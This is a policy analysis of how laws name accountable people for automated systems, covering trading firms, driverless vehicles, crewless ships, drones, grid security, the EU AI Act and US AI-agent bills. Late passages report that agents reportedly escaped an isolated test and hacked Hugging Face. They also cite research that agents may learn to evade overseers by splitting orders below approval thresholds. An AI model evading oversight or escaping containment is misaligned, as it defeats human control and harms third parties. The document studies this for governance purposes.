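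The PRA also tries to prevent some easy evasions. A firm should not split a large change into several small ones so that each gets a lighter test. A competent team that did not write the code should test it. A person has to restart trading after the kill switch has stopped it, and the firm should periodically check how quickly the switch takes effect. Risk managers should have the authority to restrict trading.

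FINRA's registration rule covers less of the process. It is meant to ensure that each firm has at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code that carries it out. Since January 2017, a lead developer has had to pass the same exam as a trader, although junior programmers need not. The rule applies to routers that decide how to divide parent orders into child orders, so it would have covered Knight's, but it does not apply to routers that only pass whole orders to an exchange. It would not have required the technician who missed the eighth server to register, because FINRA does not generally treat putting an algorithm into service as designing or modifying it.

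Choosing whom to name involves a trade-off between authority and knowledge. A chief executive can order a £100,000 precaution but may not know that the firm needs one, while a lead developer may know exactly what is missing but have no budget for it. The PRA names people at both levels, which should help if the owners tell the senior manager what they know.

The European Commission also wants a firm's arrangements to make it less dependent on a single person. This is compatible with naming individuals if each decision has one identifiable person behind it and no one person makes all the decisions. In Britain, the staff who approve an algorithm's deployment or monitor it also hold a certified function, according to Mondaq's *Effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets*. The regulators now propose to abolish annual fitness checks for certified staff, including these.

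### Did the naming make the difference?

Trading firms now do many of the things that Knight did not. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and must comply with RTS 6. All ten had adequate controls that applied before an order left the firm. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and many of these inventories showed who owned each algorithm and who could operate it. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. Firms released new algorithms slowly, and some started with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

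The FCA also found that the firms' self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. These are documented changes in how firms operate, and the approvals by senior managers depend directly on firms having named those managers. But the FCA based its findings on documents, data and meetings, and did not report how often the firms' algorithms went wrong, so the review cannot show that these changes prevented a failure.

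It is even harder to show that naming a responsible person caused firms to adopt the controls, because RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5 each imposed both requirements at once. A firm may install a cut-off because a manager fears being questioned, or just because the rule requires one.

Adequate controls and a named person accountable for them don't always go together. Some of the ten firms had adequate controls but had not clearly defined who owned them. At Knight, the chief executive certified the controls, but the router had too few of them. When the SEC adopted its rule in 2010, it believed that most brokers already had some automatic controls on orders, before any chief executive had to certify them.

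Fear of losing money is an obvious rival explanation, because any trading firm that read about Knight had good reason to check its servers, whoever's name was on the certificate. Knight's loss was about 38 times its settlement with the SEC. Two commenters on Rule 15c3-5 thought the SEC had badly underestimated the price of the technology, which they put at more than $1 million or $2 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than half of one per cent of what Knight lost in 45 minutes.

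FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that periodically test their market access controls and use the results to support the certificate their chief executive signs. If the firms would not have run those tests otherwise, the signature has changed what people do. But Knight's staff also carried out reviews before their chief executive signed, so the benefit depends on what the tests look for.

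FINRA's registration rule may offer the best chance of separating the two effects, because it required named people to register but added no technical controls. It covers algorithms that trade shares and convertible bonds but not, for example, those that trade only government bonds. A researcher with access to firms' error logs could compare the two kinds of algorithm before and after January 2017. The comparison would be imperfect because the markets differ and the same developers may work in both, but it would be more informative than counting inventories.

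Regulators still rely on signed assurances. The FCA said it had used attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm has done what the regulator asked, to make sure that some of the ten firms made progress. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, put the number of firms at two. Those attestations are more reliable than Knight's certificate only if someone at the two firms tested what they were signing for.

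Naming a responsible manager may well have a larger effect outside finance. A trading firm loses its own money within the hour when an algorithm fails, so it has a strong reason to install a cut-off even without a named manager. A water utility may lose much less from a failure than the public does, so a manager worried about having to answer for one has more safeguards left to add. This is an inference from the incentives, and the evidence from trading does not test it.

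### Experiments on people who expect questions

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment that kept the machine the same and changed only whether people expected to answer for their work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's advice although more reliable information contradicts it.

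Skitka and her colleagues had participants monitor a simulated system with an imperfect automated aid. They made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than people who did not have to answer for their work. The researchers attributed errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to a mixture of overlooking information and believing that the aid had better judgement.

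This supports the mechanism for people who watch machines, but the participants could catch the aid's mistakes because they had better information in front of them. The night supervisor at the treatment works had no such information, so accountability would not have helped her. At Knight, greater vigilance might have led somebody to open the emails, but it could hardly have made up for a display that omitted the limits and ran late.

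The result was also weaker among professionals. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in simulated flights with automated systems that sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, naming a careless manager as accountable would not make that manager careful.

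Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer for it. It also helps if they do not know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask, and more concerned with how they reached the decision than with how things turned out.

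Under other conditions, accountability leads people to protect themselves. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, which saves them from working out their own. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Accountability can even make judgement worse, because someone anxious to leave nothing out may give weight to irrelevant details.

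These were mostly laboratory studies of judgement, and they were much shorter than the work of managing a trading firm or a water utility. Still, they help to explain why Knight's certificate achieved so little. The chief executive knew which answer the SEC wanted. The router had been running for years, so there was little left to decide except whether to sign. And the chief executive had to certify that the controls complied, but not explain how anybody had reached that conclusion.

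A regulator would follow the research more closely if it told the utility's operations manager, before she approved a new treatment works, that it would ask how she chose the sensors and which failures she considered, without revealing whether it prefers one sensor or two. She would then have to think about the choice while adding a second sensor only meant changing the design. If the regulator waits until the works has been running for a year and then asks her to certify that one sensor is adequate, she will have strong reason to conclude that it is.

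## Who is named when vehicles, ships and utilities run themselves

A driverless shuttle in Germany, a cargo ship without a crew, a delivery drone and an electricity substation can all run for hours with nobody at the controls. A rule or draft rule makes a particular human responsible for each, but these people do very different work. The shuttle's supervisor decides, while passengers wait, whether it may cross a solid white line to get around a parked van. The manager at the electricity company approves a set of written policies every fifteen months. The four questions about the invented water statute are a good way to compare them: whom the rule names, for what, with what power, and over how many machines.

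### The technical supervisor on German roads

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow self-driving vehicles with no driver in areas that the authorities had approved. The government noted in the bill that EU law on vehicle approval always presupposed a driver. The Act replaces the driver with a *technical supervisor* (Technische Aufsicht), whom section 1d defines as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve driving manoeuvres for it.

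The German definition of a vehicle's technical supervisor depends on what the person can do to the machine. Someone without a working off-switch does not qualify, so a company cannot fill the post just by naming someone. The operations manager in the invented statute, by contrast, answers for 1,200 agents whether or not she can stop any of them.

Suppose a van blocks the shuttle's lane and the only way around it is across a solid line. The shuttle is not allowed to break a traffic rule on its own, so it must enter a "minimal-risk state". The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, a committee recommendation that the chamber adopted in May 2021, defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The shuttle then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends her the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, the shuttle steers itself around the van.

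The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre of her own. The shuttle must check it first and, if it would endanger anyone, go into the minimal-risk state instead. If the supervisor misreads the scene, her mistake can therefore delay the passengers, but it should not make the shuttle hit a cyclist.

Section 1e also requires technical features that make little sense without a remote supervisor. Unlike a driver, the supervisor knows only what the vehicle sends her, so it must report faults at once and signal its own condition. It must warn her with time to spare when she has to approve a manoeuvre or switch it off. It also needs a secure radio link to her, and must bring itself to a safe stop if the link breaks or an intruder gets into it.

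That is also the arrangement's weak point. The Act does not require the supervisor to watch continuously, because the vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring. She gets involved mostly when the vehicle detects a problem. If its software mistakes a child for a shadow, it will send no signal, and she will be in the same position as the water utility's night supervisor, whose display repeated the sensor's error.

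Section 1f limits what the German supervisor answers for. She must assess manoeuvres and approve them if they are safe, switch the vehicle off when it signals the need, evaluate its status signals, and contact the passengers after it stops itself. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. An implementing regulation, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, sets separate duties for the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor. The supervisor answers for her own decisions about a particular vehicle, unlike the nominee under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, who answers for what a company tells its regulator.

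A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service calls the technical supervisor a new subject of liability. She is liable only if she is at fault, while the keeper is liable to victims even without fault. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers her, so an insurer will normally pay the damages if she makes a bad decision, but she can still be prosecuted for causing an injury by negligence.

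Some of the supervisor's work is close to a formality. She must deactivate the vehicle immediately when it signals her to, but her command may add very little, because a vehicle that reaches the limits of its abilities must be able to stop by itself. Part of the role is also record-keeping, since the federal motor transport authority may collect each supervisor's name and proof of her qualifications from the vehicle's keeper.

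The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, wants to loosen the link between vehicle and individual further. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it asks the legislature to let a company or other legal person be the technical supervisor. It argues that an organisation with clearly assigned operational roles could divide the work more practically and run larger fleets.

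Bitkom has a point, because a service that runs day and night already needs several supervisors, and each shift change alters who is legally in charge of each vehicle. If the company held the post, a shift change would have no legal effect. But after a crash, investigators would still need to know who approved the manoeuvre and what that person could see at the time. The company could record who gave each approval, and the legislature should make that record compulsory if it accepts Bitkom's proposal. Otherwise the company will be able to answer for its supervisors as OpenAI's witness answered for "people".

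### A ship's master who may be ashore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, which can operate to some degree without human interaction. The code keeps the existing post of master instead of creating a new one. Every such ship should have a human master, however much of the sailing the software does, and the master is responsible for its safe operation at all times. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the text.

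The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, so a ship could have a master in Rotterdam for half the day and one in Singapore for the other half. Only one may be responsible for the ship at a time, and a new master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. These rules help an inquiry establish who was master at a particular time without first arguing about who should have been.

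If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too. This rule makes sense for a ship with six engineers aboard and a computer on the bridge. Taken literally, though, it would also apply to a crewless ship that rescues people from a sinking yacht in the mid-Atlantic, where nobody can put a master aboard. The drafters can hardly have meant this, because another chapter says that rescued people should have a way to communicate with the remote operations centre, but the text does not resolve the conflict.

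That rescue chapter best shows how keeping a master changes the ship. The main safety treaty for shipping requires masters to help people in distress at sea. A master in an office ashore still has this duty but has no crew to lower a boat. The Code therefore calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship, rescue equipment that works safely without a crew, and a safe place for rescued people to stay until they reach land. A designer concerned only with moving containers would have little reason to include any of this.

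The master's power over the ship also depends on its design. The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it, and it should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan. Anyone with control of navigation should be able to override the system by simple means that take effect immediately. The override should not depend on the system itself, because an off-switch that runs through faulty software may fail along with it.

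Approving a voyage plan can still become a mainly administrative act. The master has to check the depths and traffic when a ship first passes through an unfamiliar strait. But if a ship shuttles between the same two quays twice a day, the master will see almost the same plan seven hundred times a year, and by the third month may approve it with little thought.

Under the Code, remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from the autonomous functions, with ample time and information to do so. In the hypothetical collision that Porter and colleagues describe, the remote operator had neither, because the ship lost its link to shore as the danger appeared. The Code's chapter on connectivity calls for measures against a lost connection, including, where necessary, a *fallback state*, which is a safe condition that the designers define and test beforehand. But the Code makes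 no exception to the master's responsibility while the link is down, so a master ashore would remain responsible for a ship he could not reach.

#### One master, several ships

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time, but it does not limit a master to one ship. Other provisions are clearly written for control centres that handle several ships. Such a centre needs a separate manning document for each ship, which sets out the minimum staff, and a master plan for keeping watch over all of them. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents must approve the plan. If a centre approved for one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

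Whether one person may be the master of five ships therefore depends largely on what those flag states accept. The rest of the Code gives them reasons for caution. If a fire breaks out on one of the five, the master should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over, which could take all night. A screen that shows alerts for several ships should let staff pass the alerts for some of them to another workstation, but this does not transfer command. To hand over the other four ships properly, the master would have to brief four successors, or one successor about all four ships, while also dealing with the fire.

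An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. This is a good rule for software, because five ships that run the same version can develop the same fault in the same minute.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it applies only to cargo ships and is voluntary, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) confirms. Almost every provision uses "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the committee planned to restart its working group in December 2026 to design a period in which states test the Code and report their experience. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. For now, a state that dispensed with the master on its crewless ships would not break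 the Code, though it might well break other shipping treaties.

The Code's retention period for records deserves attention before the Code becomes binding. The Code calls for a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions, to be kept for a minimum of only thirty days, and for data stored on board to be protected during and after an incident. That works after a collision, but if a pattern of near misses comes to light in the third month, the master may no longer have the records needed to explain it. Ontario, by contrast, requires its water utilities to keep their shift logs for five years.

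### Drones: from the pilot to the manager

American drone rules currently make a pilot responsible for each flight. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations requires a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible for" the drone and "the final authority" over its operation. A pilot may normally fly only one drone at a time. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must keep the aircraft in view throughout the flight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver.

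Few delivery companies could make money on those terms. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight that would replace the pilot with a company and two kinds of staff. The operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all the company's unmanned aircraft, according to the FAA description quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The flight coordinator would have what Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* calls tactical oversight of the flights.

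The FAA describes the operations supervisor, who is a manager, in the words it uses for a pilot. A pilot exercises final authority by deciding not to take off in a gusty wind or by landing early when the battery runs low. The operations supervisor may be asleep when the wind picks up. She exercises her authority by writing the wind limit, choosing the coordinators, and grounding the fleet if she loses confidence in it. In the terms of this reference, the coordinator is a supervisor and the "operations supervisor" is a responsible officer.

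Suppose a drone carrying blood samples between two hospitals meets unexpected gusts, and the coordinator orders it to land in a park, where it injures a jogger. An inquiry would ask the coordinator why she chose the park over the car park next door. It would ask the operations supervisor how she set the wind limit, and whether two weeks' training was enough for a coordinator watching a dozen aircraft. The supervisor had no part in the landing but may have far more to explain. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists the adequacy of staff training among the supervisor's responsibilities, along with overall safety and compliance.

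Replacing the pilot with a coordinator also requires a different kind of aircraft. Nobody can fly a dozen drones by hand at once, so the proposal calls for aircraft that fly their own routes and take simple commands. The coordinator no longer flies the aircraft but must still be able to intervene, which is why the interface exists.

A pilot also watches for other aircraft, which a coordinator at a screen cannot do by eye. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that, as part of the FAA's solution, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. There would be exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between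 drones and crewed aircraft.

At a large delivery company, the operations supervisor's job could be mainly administrative. She would keep the training up to date, check that each shift had enough coordinators and deal with the FAA. At a firm with two drones that inspect power lines, someone with the same title might plan the flights and know how each aircraft tends to handle.

The proposal also moves the FAA's leverage from individuals to companies. Autonomy Global's *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes a shift from licensing individual pilots to training people for roles within a company. According to Drone U, operations supervisors would qualify through training or experience and would not need a specific FAA certificate. The FAA can suspend a negligent pilot's certificate, which puts the pilot out of work. It could not do this to a supervisor who has no certificate, so it would have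 to act against the company's authorisation or seek a fine. A careless supervisor could perhaps resign and take the same post at another company. Pilot Institute sees the whole proposal as transferring responsibility for compliance and enforcement from the FAA to the operators.

The quoted description sets no limit on how many aircraft "all unmanned aircraft" can include. Under the proposal, a package delivery company could run up to 100 active drones with the simpler of two kinds of approval, and would need the fuller kind for a larger fleet. That limit applies to the company rather than the person, so if the company grew to 1,000 drones under the fuller approval, one operations supervisor could still be the final authority over all of them.

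None of this was law in early December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the final rule since 10 July, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, sixteen months after the proposal. The agency had already missed a presidential deadline of 1 February. The final text may differ from the proposal, but probably not by much. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry audience that what the public had seen was "very much what's coming".

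### A senior manager for the grid's computers

Electricity networks have long run partly by themselves. When lightning strikes a line, a protective relay disconnects it in a fraction of a second, before anyone in the control room notices. Many of these relays are now networked computers, so an attacker may be able to reach them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for protecting them.

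NERC's *CIP-003-9* requires every company it covers to identify a "CIP Senior Manager by name", so a job title or a committee is not enough. The company must document any change within 30 calendar days. As evidence, the standard suggests a dated document in which a high-level official designates the person. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that check compliance, explains that there must be a single manager and that auditors will want proof that the company had one throughout the audit period. The guide is for companies whose systems could do relatively little damage to the wider grid, and the requirement applies to them too.

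The CIP Senior Manager is responsible for how the company carries out the security standards and continues to comply with them, but not for running the grid. If a relay wrongly disconnects a hospital because an engineer entered the wrong setting, she is responsible only if the error came from a breakdown in security. Certified control-room operators have the authority to reconnect lines and shed load. NERC's definition gives her "overall authority" for leading the security work, which is more than the invented water statute gives the operations manager.

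The senior manager's most regular duty is to approve the company's cyber security policies at least every 15 calendar months, a requirement that also appears in a draft of a later version, NERC's *CIP-003-11* (2024). She cannot delegate this duty, because the standards allow her to delegate specific actions only where they say so, and the policy requirement mentions no delegate. Where delegation is allowed, the company must record the delegate, the actions delegated and the start date, and the senior manager must approve the delegation. Delegations remain in force when she leaves, so her successor inherits the delegates and should probably read the list on the first day.

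An older version of the standard, as reproduced in TIBCO's *CIP-003*, required her or her delegate to authorise every exception to the company's own security policy. An exception applies to a particular machine, such as an old controller that cannot accept a strong password, and whoever approves it has to ask what could go wrong.

CIP-003 does not require equipment to have any switch, alarm or display for the CIP Senior Manager, but the role does affect how equipment is maintained. A companion standard, CIP-007, governs security updates for the more important systems. If a company cannot install an update promptly, it must write a plan with a date for dealing with the weakness, and it needs the approval of the CIP Senior Manager or a delegate to extend that date. A known flaw in a control system can therefore stay open past the date only if an identifiable person agrees, whereas without the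 rule it could stay open for years because nobody got round to fixing it.

The rest of the role is mainly administrative. A manager can approve a policy without knowing whether anyone follows it, much as Knight Capital's chief executive certified controls that would not have stopped the router. An auditor who finds a name, a date and a signature learns only that the company keeps good records. The penalties for breaking the standards also fall on the company. The auditor can question the named manager, but the standard itself sets no consequences for her if her answers are poor.

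### The water operator by comparison

American water systems name someone who works much closer to the machinery. In Washington State, the operator in responsible charge, or a designee, must always be reachable and able to act within two hours. If an electricity company's CIP Senior Manager resigns on 1 March, the company has until the end of the month to document the change.

The timing differs because each person has a different job. Contaminated water can reach a kitchen tap the same evening, whereas a security policy that is a month out of date has probably not hurt anyone yet. The difference in jobs also affects what equipment is needed. If a treatment plant runs unattended at night while its operator is at home, requiring the operator to be reachable does little good unless the plant can send an alarm to the operator's phone. Substations have no comparable link to the CIP Senior Manager,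 because nobody expects her to respond to alarms.

Qualifications differ in the same way. The water operator has to pass an exam on subjects such as treatment and disinfection, while the CIP Senior Manager needs seniority. The operator has the knowledge and the manager has the authority, as with lead developers and chief executives at trading firms. The operator's job can become administrative too. Small American water systems often share a contract operator, and an operator who visits a village well once a week to take readings and signs the monthly report is in charge of it mostly on paper.

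Under the water rule alone, the utility with 1,200 agents would have someone who could respond to an alarm, but too slowly to keep up with the agents. Under a rule like CIP-003, it would have someone senior to approve the agents' limits, but that person might not hear about a poisoning until the next morning. Unlike either rule, the German approach lists what a machine must be able to do before anyone may answer for it. For a dosing agent, the list might include stopping the pump when the agent loses its connection to the supervisor and asking for approval before exceeding a set dose.

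The more quickly a person may have to act, the more these rules require of the machine. Germany's law and the shipping code specify alerts, data links and overrides because a supervisor or master may have to intervene during a journey. For CIP-003, a dated document is enough. None of the four regimes limits how many machines one person can be responsible for.

| | German road vehicles | Autonomous ships | US drones under Part 108 | North American electricity, CIP-003 |
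|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A technical supervisor, who must be a natural person | A human master, aboard or ashore; one at a time for each ship | An operations supervisor for the company; flight coordinators for the flights | One CIP Senior Manager, identified by name |
| For what | Approving manoeuvres, switching the vehicle off, responding to its signals | The ship's safe operation at all times | Supervisor: safety, compliance and training; coordinator: tactical oversight | Carrying out the cyber security standards and keeping to them |
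| With what power | Can deactivate the vehicle and approve or specify manoeuvres, but the vehicle must reject dangerous ones | Can intervene, override navigation, and approve or withhold approval of the voyage plan | Supervisor: final authority over operations; coordinator: can intervene in flights | Approves policies and can delegate some other approvals; no power to operate the grid |
| Over how many machines | No maximum in the Act | No maximum in the Code; flag states approve staffing | All the company's drones | All the company's systems that the standards cover |
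| Technical effect of the role | Vehicle proposes manoeuvres, sends data and stops if the link fails | Rescue equipment that works without a crew; no voyage plan runs without approval | Aircraft fly themselves and accept simple commands | None in CIP-003; a companion standard requires approval for late security fixes |
| Mainly administrative when | The vehicle asks the supervisor to confirm a stop it could make alone | The master approves the same short route every day | The supervisor of a large fleet manages training and records | The manager renews policies without checking whether staff follow them |
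| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 2021 | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Proposed, not final | Binding standard |

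## Whom the rules for AI systems name

Cars, ships and power grids had people in charge of them before software took over, so lawmakers could adapt existing roles. General rules on AI cover many machines that never had a driver or captain, and most of these rules place their duties on companies. For example, DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) reports that a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require companies that offer AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. This requirement would not place a duty on any individual employee.

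*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons. A company is a legal person, so the utility could register all 1,200 of its agents in its own name, leaving a regulator no individual to question.

### The EU's unnamed overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human involvement but seldom requires the people involved to be named. For each high-risk AI system, it divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The utility's supplier would be the provider of the dosing agents, and the utility would be the deployer.

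Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely with a stop button or similar means. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

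This division makes sense because the utility cannot add a stop button to software it did not write, and the supplier cannot choose the utility's night staff. In the chlorine case, the obvious overseer would be the night supervisor, and a regulator could ask the supplier why it gave her no reading from a second sensor and never told the utility to install one. If she had seen the problem but lacked permission to stop the pump, the regulator would question the utility instead.

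Neither company generally has to tell anyone who the overseer is. The Act comes closest to requiring named overseers for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's log must identify them. The provider's declaration that a system meets the Act's requirements must also carry the name and function of whoever signed it. That person vouches for the system when it goes on sale, much as Knight Capital's chief executive vouched for the firm's controls, but doesn't have to be involved in running it.

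The Act does not make the overseer personally liable either. It fines providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An individual can be fined if she is the deployer, as a doctor in sole practice might be. National criminal law could also apply to an overseer who slept through an alarm, but it could do so without the Act.

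These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in summer 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. The earlier date is for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and parts of critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval. A system in service before its date is generally exempt until somebody changes its design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installed its agents in 2026 could run them for years without assigning an overseer.

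The agents might also fall outside the high-risk category. The list includes safety components used in supplying water, which a recital describes as protecting people or infrastructure without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. An agent that only watches for excess chlorine fits this description, but the utility's lawyers could argue that an agent that runs the chlorine pump does not, even though that agent's failure would be more dangerous.

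Many commercial agents are clearly not on the list of high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Articles 14 and 26(2) would not require anyone to oversee such an agent, because shopkeeping is not a listed use.

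### Actions that a person can follow and halt

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents, because companies build agents to work largely without people. The Act is written as if a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterwards.

In recruitment, a program that ranks candidates produces a list, which a recruiter can read and reject before anybody gets a letter. An agent, by contrast, may rank the candidates, email the rejections and book the interviews within a minute. The recruiter still has a stop button, but it can't recall emails the agent has already sent. The overseer of the pumping station would have had no reason to press hers, because every burst looked normal.

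Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the same difficulty to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A European overseer in that position would mostly be reading one AI system's reports about another.

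Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, add that training by trial and error may teach an agent to evade its overseers. An agent that earns its reward by completing purchases could learn to split a large order into several too small to need approval. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If the pumping agent is high-risk and drifts in this way, a better overseer would not make it lawful once the duties apply.

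Article 14 is more flexible than the criticism suggests. It requires oversight measures proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, and it does not require a person to approve each step. A supplier could argue that it complies if it builds in a maximum dose and an automatic stop, and lets the overseer tighten the limits after inspecting what the agent did. This would resemble the anticipatory oversight that Baum, Kiener and colleagues recommend. But the supplier cannot be sure that it would be enough. As of early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

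### Names on file

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under it, an organisation should divide responsibility for an agent among its managers, product teams, security staff and users. It should also choose the points at which a person must approve an action, such as a payment or the permanent deletion of data. This advice is more practical for agents than a general duty to make oversight possible. However, the framework is voluntary, and organisations do not have to show outsiders who is responsible for what. A discussion paper on liability followed in May 2026, but it creates no duties.

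China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require services that can sway public opinion to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. These include the provider's name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. According to accounts of the online form, providers must also name a person responsible for algorithm security, though the rules' own list does not mention one. If the form does require this, the regulator knows whom to contact before anything goes wrong, but not whether that person can change the algorithm.

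The Australian government's AI policy requires most federal agencies to designate one or more accountable officials and give their names to the Digital Transformation Agency. These officials are accountable for how their agency carries out the policy, but not necessarily for every AI system it uses. A later version of the policy adds an accountable owner for particular uses, creating two levels similar to those that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects at trading firms. The policy covers only agencies' own use of AI, so it did not require anyone at OpenAI to explain the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

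New York came close to adopting a similar rule for companies. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required a large AI developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Lawmakers then rewrote the Act to resemble California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and may not include the requirement to designate senior personnel. Even the original wording let a developer divide the responsibility among several people.

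### A bill about hacking

In the United States, the most direct attempt to hold people accountable for what AI agents do followed an attack in July 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

It is hard to say who, if anyone, committed a crime, and Just Security says the result could be "real victims and real damage, but no obvious person to punish". Part of the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, a prosecutor could call it reckless to disable a powerful model's safeguards, set it to exploit software flaws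 and leave it some access to the internet. But the access itself must also be intentional, and running a test is different from intending to enter Hugging Face. Ballard Spahr notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offenders.

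The operator's rule, as summarised, seems to depend on whether the agent was reckless, which courts have no established way to decide. Hawley's own account is easier to apply. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A utility that gave an agent its administrator passwords and no limits might meet that test. A utility probably would not meet it if its agent was well confined but found an unknown flaw.

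Developers' liability depends heavily on the words "had reason to know". Suppose a six-person firm builds a bookkeeping agent on a model it has bought. The model's published test results show that it is good at breaking into computers, but nobody at the firm has read them. The firm therefore has reason to know what its agent can do, even though it doesn't know. If only actual knowledge counted, as in Hawley's description before the announcement, the firm would escape liability, and other developers would have an incentive not to test for hacking. The broader wording removes that incentive but also makes carelessness a crime.

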